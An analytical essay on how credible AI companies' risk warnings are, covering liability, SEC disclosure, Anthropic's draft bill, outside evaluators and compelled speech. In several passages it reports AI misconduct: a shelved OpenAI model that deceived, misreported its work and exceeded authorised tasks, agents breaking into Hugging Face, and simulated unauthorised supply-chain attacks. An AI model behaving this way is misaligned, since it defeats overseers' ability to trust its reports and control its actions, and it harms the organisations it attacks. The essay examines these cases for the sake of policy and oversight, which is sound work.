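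David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, is the best-known supporter of the regulatory theory. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down, since their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He suspected them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law, an approval process that would override product liability, and friendly evaluators to police weaker competitors. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, people would know that this was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a similar charge from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which claimed that Amodei's proposal would hold China back through "regulatory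 monopolies".

We would expect a company with this motive to support rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Anthropic's record is mixed. It supported California's SB 53, which places the heaviest burden on large developers such as Anthropic. In July Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he admitted such a ban would shield his company from competition.

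But Anthropic also drafted a federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that some of the bill's wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. The bill looks more like an attempt to lighten Anthropic's own obligations than to burden its competitors, though it could be both.

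### Statements against interest

People usually give more weight to a statement that damages the speaker, because liars tend to lie to their own advantage. American courts apply this idea when a witness can't testify. They may admit something she said earlier if it was so damaging to her that a reasonable person would have said it only if she believed it.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited the rule in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he confessed but said the drugs belonged to someone else. The Court held that the rule covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, since people often mix the truth with falsehoods that shift the blame.

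Readers should divide AI companies' warnings in the same way. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it admitted that its safeguards were too weak for a general release of Mythos Preview, which was damaging. It also predicted that other developers would soon catch up, which gave organisations a reason to join the project quickly.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an investor thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to be sincere or just promoting their product, and that 90% of sincere leaders would call the technology powerful and dangerous, as would 60% of promoters. That warning should raise her estimate that the leaders are sincere from 50% to 60%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If 40% of sincere leaders but only 4% of promoters would admit to having no plan for controlling the technology, that admission should raise her estimate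 from 50% to about 91%.

General warnings about AI are more like the 60% case because they both help and hurt the company. Safety attracts staff, for example. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Warnings also make a model sound capable, which matters to businesses that want it to do difficult work.

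The warnings can also hurt Anthropic. It told investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. In August the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for helping to turn Americans against data centres, which Anthropic needs. Amodei replied in posts that he had discussed benefits and risks about equally and that the public distrusted the industry for other reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Outsiders cannot add up these gains and losses, so it is unclear whether the warnings are against Anthropic's interest.

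### What have the companies given up?

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei answered such doubts by listing safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including the delay of Mythos and strict filters on biology. He acknowledged that critics could find an ulterior motive for each decision.

The restricted release of Mythos illustrates the problem. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, then released Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards, on June 9. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the safeguards limit its use for hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers). The limits on distillation also protect Anthropic from competitors who want to copy its work.

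Harm that a company brings on itself is evidence that its warnings are sincere only if the company expected that harm. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, argues that Anthropic hurt itself financially with limits that customers constantly complained about, and invited government scrutiny by publicising Mythos's hacking abilities. On June 12, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. The government had never used export controls on an AI model before, so Anthropic probably didn't foresee these restrictions.

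The limited release also had commercial advantages, since "too dangerous to sell" is excellent publicity for a tool that finds security flaws. But the thousands of serious flaws that partners found show that the ability was real. Anthropic's caution is therefore decent evidence that it took the hacking risk seriously, and almost no evidence about extinction.

An older decision is harder to explain as marketing. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude but held it back for more safety testing, partly because Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei knew he was giving up a valuable opportunity, though he could not have known how valuable. Few people outside the company had heard of Claude, so withholding it could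 not have done much for Anthropic's reputation at the time.

OpenAI made a more recent sacrifice on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as being less "lazy" when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that it would act without permission.

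OpenAI was evidently willing to postpone sales because of a failed alignment test. But the shelved model's faults would also have annoyed paying customers, who dislike an agent that lies about its work, and Sacks had argued two weeks earlier that giving up some power for reliability was "simply good business." Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it Critical for hacking, because it trusted the safeguards around it. A better test of OpenAI's sincerity is whether it would hold back a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people. The delay was also short, since OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by mid-November.

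Outsiders can also compare a company's warnings with how it uses its computing. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work advanced safety and capability equally, it was classed as capability work.

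Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks. The 6% may seem small beside that claim, and small for a company that fears catastrophe, but it measures only computing. A team that interviews biologists or reads a model's outputs may need many people and few chips, while training a slightly better model can use an enormous number of chips. The figure also covers a single week, which may be unrepresentative, and Anthropic decided which work counted as safety.

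A series of such figures would be more informative. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated a slowdown. If developers did slow down and the safety share stayed at 6%, it would be hard to believe that Anthropic was using the extra time to let risk prevention catch up, as Amodei proposed. Outsiders would also need to trust the numbers. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that basic disclosures of computing are not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit loopholes. They think stricter audits could reduce the error to about 6%.

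Critics can reply that the companies are still racing despite all these sacrifices. Calvin's list included Anthropic's team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic kept its commitment to pause while its valuation rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion, but had dropped it by the time the valuation reached $380 billion. The article doesn't claim that the money caused the change.

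Sacks told CBS News, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, that it makes no sense to run a frontier AI company if you think frontier AI will end humanity. But suppose Amodei thinks the chance of disaster is 25% if Anthropic stays at the frontier and 27% if it leaves the lead to less careful companies. He would then have a reason to continue, however frightened he was.

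But an executive who cared only about money would also keep racing and could give the same explanation, so racing is poor evidence of what anyone believes. An offer from OpenAI to match a slowdown would be a much better test of what Anthropic believes, because Anthropic could no longer say that its closest rival would take the lead. Altman has already supported the idea in public, although antitrust law and competition from China give both companies reasons to hesitate.

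### Expertise about models and forecasts of extinction

Sacks conceded in his post that he didn't see what Amodei and Altman saw in their labs. Developers test models months before the public can use them, so they usually know more than their critics about the models they already have.

That advantage counts for most when someone else can check the evidence. Privileged access gave Anthropic more data for its February 2026 risk report, but METR reviewed part of the report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the sample size and how the questions were framed, and thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk.

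Nobody has a comparable advantage in forecasting human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Amodei told CBS News that people can check some of his claims now, but others depend on the future. His nearer-term predictions provide a partial record. In 2023 he warned senators about the risk of biological attacks within two to three years, a period that has now passed. By October 2026 he was reporting worrying results from trials testing whether models help with biological weapons, and possible attempts at misuse that Anthropic had blocked. He seems to have been broadly right about where the technology was going, although the public knows of no large attack. But predicting what models can do is much easier than predicting whether they will kill everyone, which also depends on safeguards, governments and luck.

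Independent estimates of that risk vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-term questions) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median expert on AI or other catastrophic risks put it at 3%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is much higher than either, even though it covers only a decade.

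When the institute checked the participants' shorter-term predictions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had expected it to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between how accurate participants were on those predictions and how high they put the long-term risk. The superforecasters' disagreement with Hubinger is therefore not enough reason to dismiss his figure, though their mistakes don't prove him right.

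Many AI researchers take the danger seriously but disagree about how likely it is. In a 2025 study by Severin Field, 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power or resist shutdown. This idea is a central argument for the danger, so some of the disagreement may come from people who haven't considered it.

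Another 2025 study, by the Forecasting Research Institute, is more useful for judging what companies say about particular models. The institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. That increase means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Most of the experts thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030, but further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. The experts also thought that strong safeguards on models, together with screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the risk down to about 0.4%.

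These forecasts are still guesses, but they connect the danger to a model's score on a test, which a developer can measure. A company that reports this score gives outsiders a reason to revise their estimates, which a general warning about biology does not.

### Which statements deserve the most weight?

Some of the best-supported statements concern fairly small dangers. Ranked by how well they support a claim about risk, from strongest to weakest, companies' statements fall roughly in this order:

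1. Incident reports, because something happened and the victim can often confirm it, as Hugging Face did. A company's explanation of an incident deserves less trust than the facts. Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained its own agents' hacking, and later retreated from that claim.
2. Test results, because other people can repeat the test. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) in simulations. Such results may not carry over to the real world, especially if the model recognises the test.
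3. Statements about safeguards. A developer can show that a safeguard stopped the attacks it tried, but not that it will stop every attack. Since safeguards help to sell models, an admission that they are weak is more credible than an assurance that they are strong.
4. Forecasts, which deserve more weight if they have a date and a clear outcome. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. People will be able to check whether that happened, although he described only what "could" happen.
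5. Personal probabilities of extinction. Informed people disagree about them by a factor of more than 25. A high figure from someone who works on the problem is a good reason to ask what he has seen, and his answer may be much better evidence than the number.

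## Would tying duties to warnings make companies say less?

Suppose a developer finds signs that its new model could help someone attack hospitals, and its executives must decide whether to warn the public. They expect a frank warning to bring in $150 million from customers who would trust the company more. Their lawyers think it would add two percentage points to the chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit, because victims could more easily prove what the company knew. That raises the expected loss from the lawsuit by $200 million. The warning would leave the company $50 million worse off on average, so it stays silent.

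A company with an equally dangerous model that never considers warning anyone also avoids the extra $200 million. The main objection to making companies answer for their warnings is that careful companies pay more than silent ones. The public also loses, because a hospital might have fixed its software if it had been warned, and the company doesn't count that benefit when it decides whether to speak.

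These figures are invented, and a small change in them would reverse the decision. If the warning added only one percentage point, it would cost $100 million and the company would publish it. Staying silent can also cost money, because a jury may be harsher on a company that hid what it knew. The decision therefore depends heavily on how likely the hidden knowledge is to come out.

Companies that warn of danger may worry about government action as well as lawsuits. Anthropic claims that its safety advocacy has drawn government action that its rivals may not face. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* recounts that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026. The June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed. The Pentagon dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance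 or fully autonomous weapons, and the June restrictions concerned the models' hacking abilities, so neither was simply a punishment for warning people. But executives at other companies may still conclude that keeping quiet is safer.

### Doctors, pilots and listed companies

There seems to be no study of whether AI companies say less when they fear lawsuits, but researchers have studied similar problems in medicine, aviation and finance.

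Most US states have apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Many protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) tested the laws with eight years of claims from an insurer that covered 90% of US doctors in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made little difference for surgeons. One explanation is that an apology alerts a patient to a mistake she would otherwise have missed.

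An earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu (2011) was more encouraging, finding that the laws led to faster settlements and smaller payments for severe injuries. But it used a public database that includes only claims that ended in a payment. The later study also counted claims that failed, but it covered only one specialty. Neither study measured how often doctors apologised, so they don't show whether the laws made doctors more candid. They suggest that keeping a warning out of court won't remove all the legal risk of giving it, because victims can still learn from it whom to sue.

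The University of Michigan's hospitals tried admitting mistakes and offering compensation at the same time. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell by more than half. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not explain the whole drop.

Aviation provides better evidence about candour. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. It soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally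 doesn't penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

Denmark made a similar change in 2001, when it promised confidentiality and immunity to air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes promptly. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so immunity can't explain the whole increase. An AI regulator would find it hard to offer the same anonymity, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone who read an anonymous report about a very capable model could probably guess which developer sent it.

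The evidence from finance is mixed. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) examined companies involved in 827 shareholder lawsuits over disclosure and found that they told investors less afterwards. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts after Congress created a legal safe harbour for forecasts in 1995. Both results support the objection that tying duties to warnings would make companies say less. But Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) compared companies affected by three legal changes with companies that were not, and found that companies issued fewer forecasts when lawsuits became harder to bring and more when lawsuits became easier.

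Risk factors are a closer comparison because they are warnings. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) found that before the SEC required risk factors in annual reports, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more of them and wrote them more clearly. That makes sense, because warning investors helps protect a company if they sue. If the warning in the hospital example also cut the chance of losing a $6 billion shareholder lawsuit by one percentage point, it would save the company an expected $60 million, enough to make the company issue it.

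Fear of investor lawsuits can lead companies to issue many warnings that aren't useful. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), published by a law firm that represents investors, reports that nearly three quarters of S&P 500 companies had called AI a material risk in their annual reports by August 2025. Eleven of them warned of damage to their reputations without explaining what might cause it.

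### Four ways to make a warning cheaper

Lawmakers could change the company's decision by lowering the cost of a warning or raising the cost of silence. This table applies some possible rules to the hospital example, in millions of dollars:

| Rule | Result of warning | Result of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 150 − 200 = −50 | 0 | Silence |
| No punitive damages based on a good-faith warning, where these make up 40% of the judgment | 150 − 120 = +30 | 0 | Warn |
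| Every developer must publish its test results, so the warning adds only half a percentage point | 150 − 50 = +100 | 0 | Warn |
| Whistleblowers have protection, so there is a 25% chance that hidden knowledge comes out and adds four percentage points | −50 | −100 | Warn |

Protecting good-faith warnings is the most direct remedy, but it could hurt victims. If a court excluded the warning altogether, the family of a patient who died in the attack might lose their best evidence. Excluding it only from the decision on punitive damages would leave their compensation intact. The protection should not cover a company that buries a known defect in a long list of general dangers. It makes most sense for warnings about future models, where a company knows least and the public has few other ways to learn what the company thinks.

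A duty to publish test results works differently, because it also reveals what silent companies know. Legislators can apply it to every developer above a certain size or level of capability, whatever the developer says about risk, as the state AI safety laws largely do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that takes this approach. Its binding duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The duties cover safety incidents, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

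The draft would also stop states, for three years, from regulating how companies build AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but thought this restriction would make it do more harm than good.

Revenue is an easy trigger to measure, but a company with little revenue could still train a dangerous model. A trigger based on test results measures the danger more directly, but if a bad result brings expensive duties, developers have a reason to test less or use easier tests. They could then miss dangers they would otherwise have warned about. A law that relies on test results therefore has to specify which tests developers must run, or let someone else run them.

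Whistleblower rights make silence riskier for companies by making secrets harder to keep. They work best if employees know which danger the company is hiding and trust the protection enough to use it. A company can weaken these rights by limiting what each employee knows.

A confidential report to a regulator would increase the risk of a lawsuit less than a public warning would. But customers wouldn't see it, so the company wouldn't earn the $150 million. Few companies would file such reports voluntarily unless they got something in return, as pilots do. California instead requires large developers to send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A regulator can act on these summaries, but hospitals can't use them to protect themselves because they never see them.

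### Telling investors when AI goes wrong

The SEC could require companies to disclose what has happened instead of what they fear. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose copying the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks. Under that rule, a listed company must report a cyberattack on Form 8-K, a short notice to investors, within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. The company must also describe in its annual report how it manages such risks.

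Under the proposal, the SEC would first publish guidance on which AI incidents matter to investors, such as major outages, mistakes that require compensating many customers, or significant changes to a model's safeguards. It would then add an AI incident item to Form 8-K and a section to the annual report on how the company uses, tests and oversees AI. It would also prosecute companies that mislead investors about AI. Finally, companies that raise billions privately could no longer avoid public reporting.

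The last part requires undoing changes that Congress made in 2012. Before then, a company had to report publicly once it had 500 registered shareholders. It can now have up to 2,000 without reporting, provided fewer than 500 of them fall below the wealth or income levels for accredited investors. Employees paid in shares don't count, and a fund with many investors counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count each fund's investors and limit private fundraising to, for example, $1 billion over a company's lifetime. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so this part now matters mainly for OpenAI.

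Strauss and colleagues argue that companies disclose too little, citing 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. An AI model classified about two thirds of those with enough text as positive in tone. Most of the filings concerned deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies use the form largely for such announcements, so this is weaker evidence that they withheld safety information than it seems. The filings do show that companies have no obvious place to report AI incidents, since many used a voluntary category for miscellaneous news.

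Strauss and colleagues prefer a test based on effects on the business to "arbitrary technical thresholds" because investors and courts already understand such effects. A duty to report incidents also doesn't penalise companies for speaking openly about future risks, since it applies even to a company that has never warned of anything. But a dangerous near miss may cost a company almost nothing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without doing much financial damage, so a listed company in OpenAI's position might have decided that investors didn't need a report. A test based on capability would catch some of these cases earlier.

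The SEC is unlikely to adopt the proposal soon. According to the Pomerantz Monitor, the agency has no disclosure rule specific to AI, and its chair, Paul Atkins, began his term by withdrawing proposed disclosure rules. He wants companies to disclose only what is material. Strauss and colleagues accept that principle but think AI already matters enough to investors to justify more disclosure.

### Anthropic's draft bill

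On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would register with the department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result.

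An evaluator would have to tell the department within 72 hours if it found an imminent danger of roughly the kind and size that California's SB 53 calls a catastrophic risk. The department could not stop the model on its own. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other federal agency could stop the model.

Under these rules a developer would gain little by keeping quiet, since the evaluator would have to report. But if the developer can hire a different evaluator next year, the evaluator might want to keep quiet about a danger too, to avoid losing a customer. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, promised to propose ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

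Critics objected most that the bill would override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, including much of California's SB 53. Anthropic had supported that law in September 2025, saying that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington," The Decoder reported in *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Ketan Ramakrishnan, the liability scholar, called the draft "astonishingly bad." Mowshowitz argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) that states would give up important laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He infers that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

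Charlie Bullock was kinder. He thought the draft "pretty reasonable", and better than another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, at guaranteeing auditors access to information. But he thought it weaker than that bill in giving regulators almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to stop a model in an emergency. He added that someone who cares about safety might accept this if she didn't trust the president to use those powers fairly. Anthropic has an obvious reason for that distrust after its experience in 2026.

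David Sacks objected from the other side, arguing that the bill's low threshold for a frontier model could burden startups. Cimino replied, in remarks thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that federal law should override state safety laws only if it is very strong. He promised to clarify the states' remaining role and said the draft preserves state common law on liability. The patient's family could therefore still use a developer's warning as evidence, so the bill would not remove that legal risk of giving warnings. But it would narrow the gap between developers that give warnings and those that stay silent, because the silent ones would also have to publish reports.

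### What may outside evaluators publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some independent evaluators access without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. An evaluator can examine the secret evidence and publish a conclusion, so in principle outsiders no longer depend on the company's willingness to warn them.

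| Evaluator and developer | What it may publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without approval | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Findings that Anthropic approves | It reviews only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports with its methods and conclusions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
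| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on OpenAI's tests of alignment | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR has the strongest terms. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. If they think a redaction is unjustified, they can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

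The terms vary more at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on November 16. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

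Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is frank about the pilot's restrictions. Transluce will work at OpenAI for six weeks without payment, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. The full report will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. But Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI.

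In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and chooses which employees they can meet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

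Employees may also hesitate to speak. Thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the researchers' former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

METR's November report on Anthropic shows the value and limits of outside evaluation. Less than two weeks before Anthropic priced its shares, the report informed investors that AI research at the company was accelerating. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

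He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That candor could help a plaintiff, because an evaluator's report is normally hearsay, but a court can treat a statement the company endorses as the company's own. While access remains voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in takes a risk that its more secretive rivals avoid.

### Can the government make a company warn?

If companies won't warn voluntarily, a legislature could try to force them, but the First Amendment limits what it can make them say. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. States have considerable freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service,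 if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

The Court limited that freedom in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about free or low-cost abortions available elsewhere. The Court ruled for them because the notices did not describe the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial subject.

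Scientific disagreement can also make a warning controversial. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller. An international agency had classified it as probably causing cancer, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. Experts disagree even more about whether AI will kill everyone, so a law that made OpenAI put a warning that it will on ChatGPT would probably fail in court. A law that made OpenAI report how often a model broke into a test network would be much more likely to survive, because that number is a fact about the product.

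Compulsory risk assessments fall between these cases. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The court thought the state was making companies give opinions about speech and act as censors. An AI developer could cite this decision against a law that required it to estimate the chance of catastrophe. California could reply that an assessment of whether a model can attack a power station concerns what the product does, not whether lawful speech is harmful. California's argument seems better, but it is weaker for a forecast about future models.

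Investor disclosures can raise the same problem. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an SEC rule that made some companies state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The term means free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges thought the required statement forced companies to accept moral responsibility for a war. An 8-K notice that a model had failed and cost the company money would be easier to defend.

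The First Amendment does not stop plaintiffs from using a company's voluntary warnings against it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that courts may use speech as evidence of a person's motive or intent. But a statute that required safeguards only from developers that call AI dangerous would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. It would burden one side of a public debate, while a developer that dismissed the danger could build the same model without the safeguards. A duty based on what the model can do avoids this problem.

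Officials also can't punish a company for its opinions. The Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that a regulator may not use threats against other businesses to suppress a group's advocacy. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked some of the government's measures against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, finding they were probably retaliation for its public criticism. A company claiming retaliation must prove why officials acted, which is harder when they have a plausible security reason, as they did for the restrictions in June.
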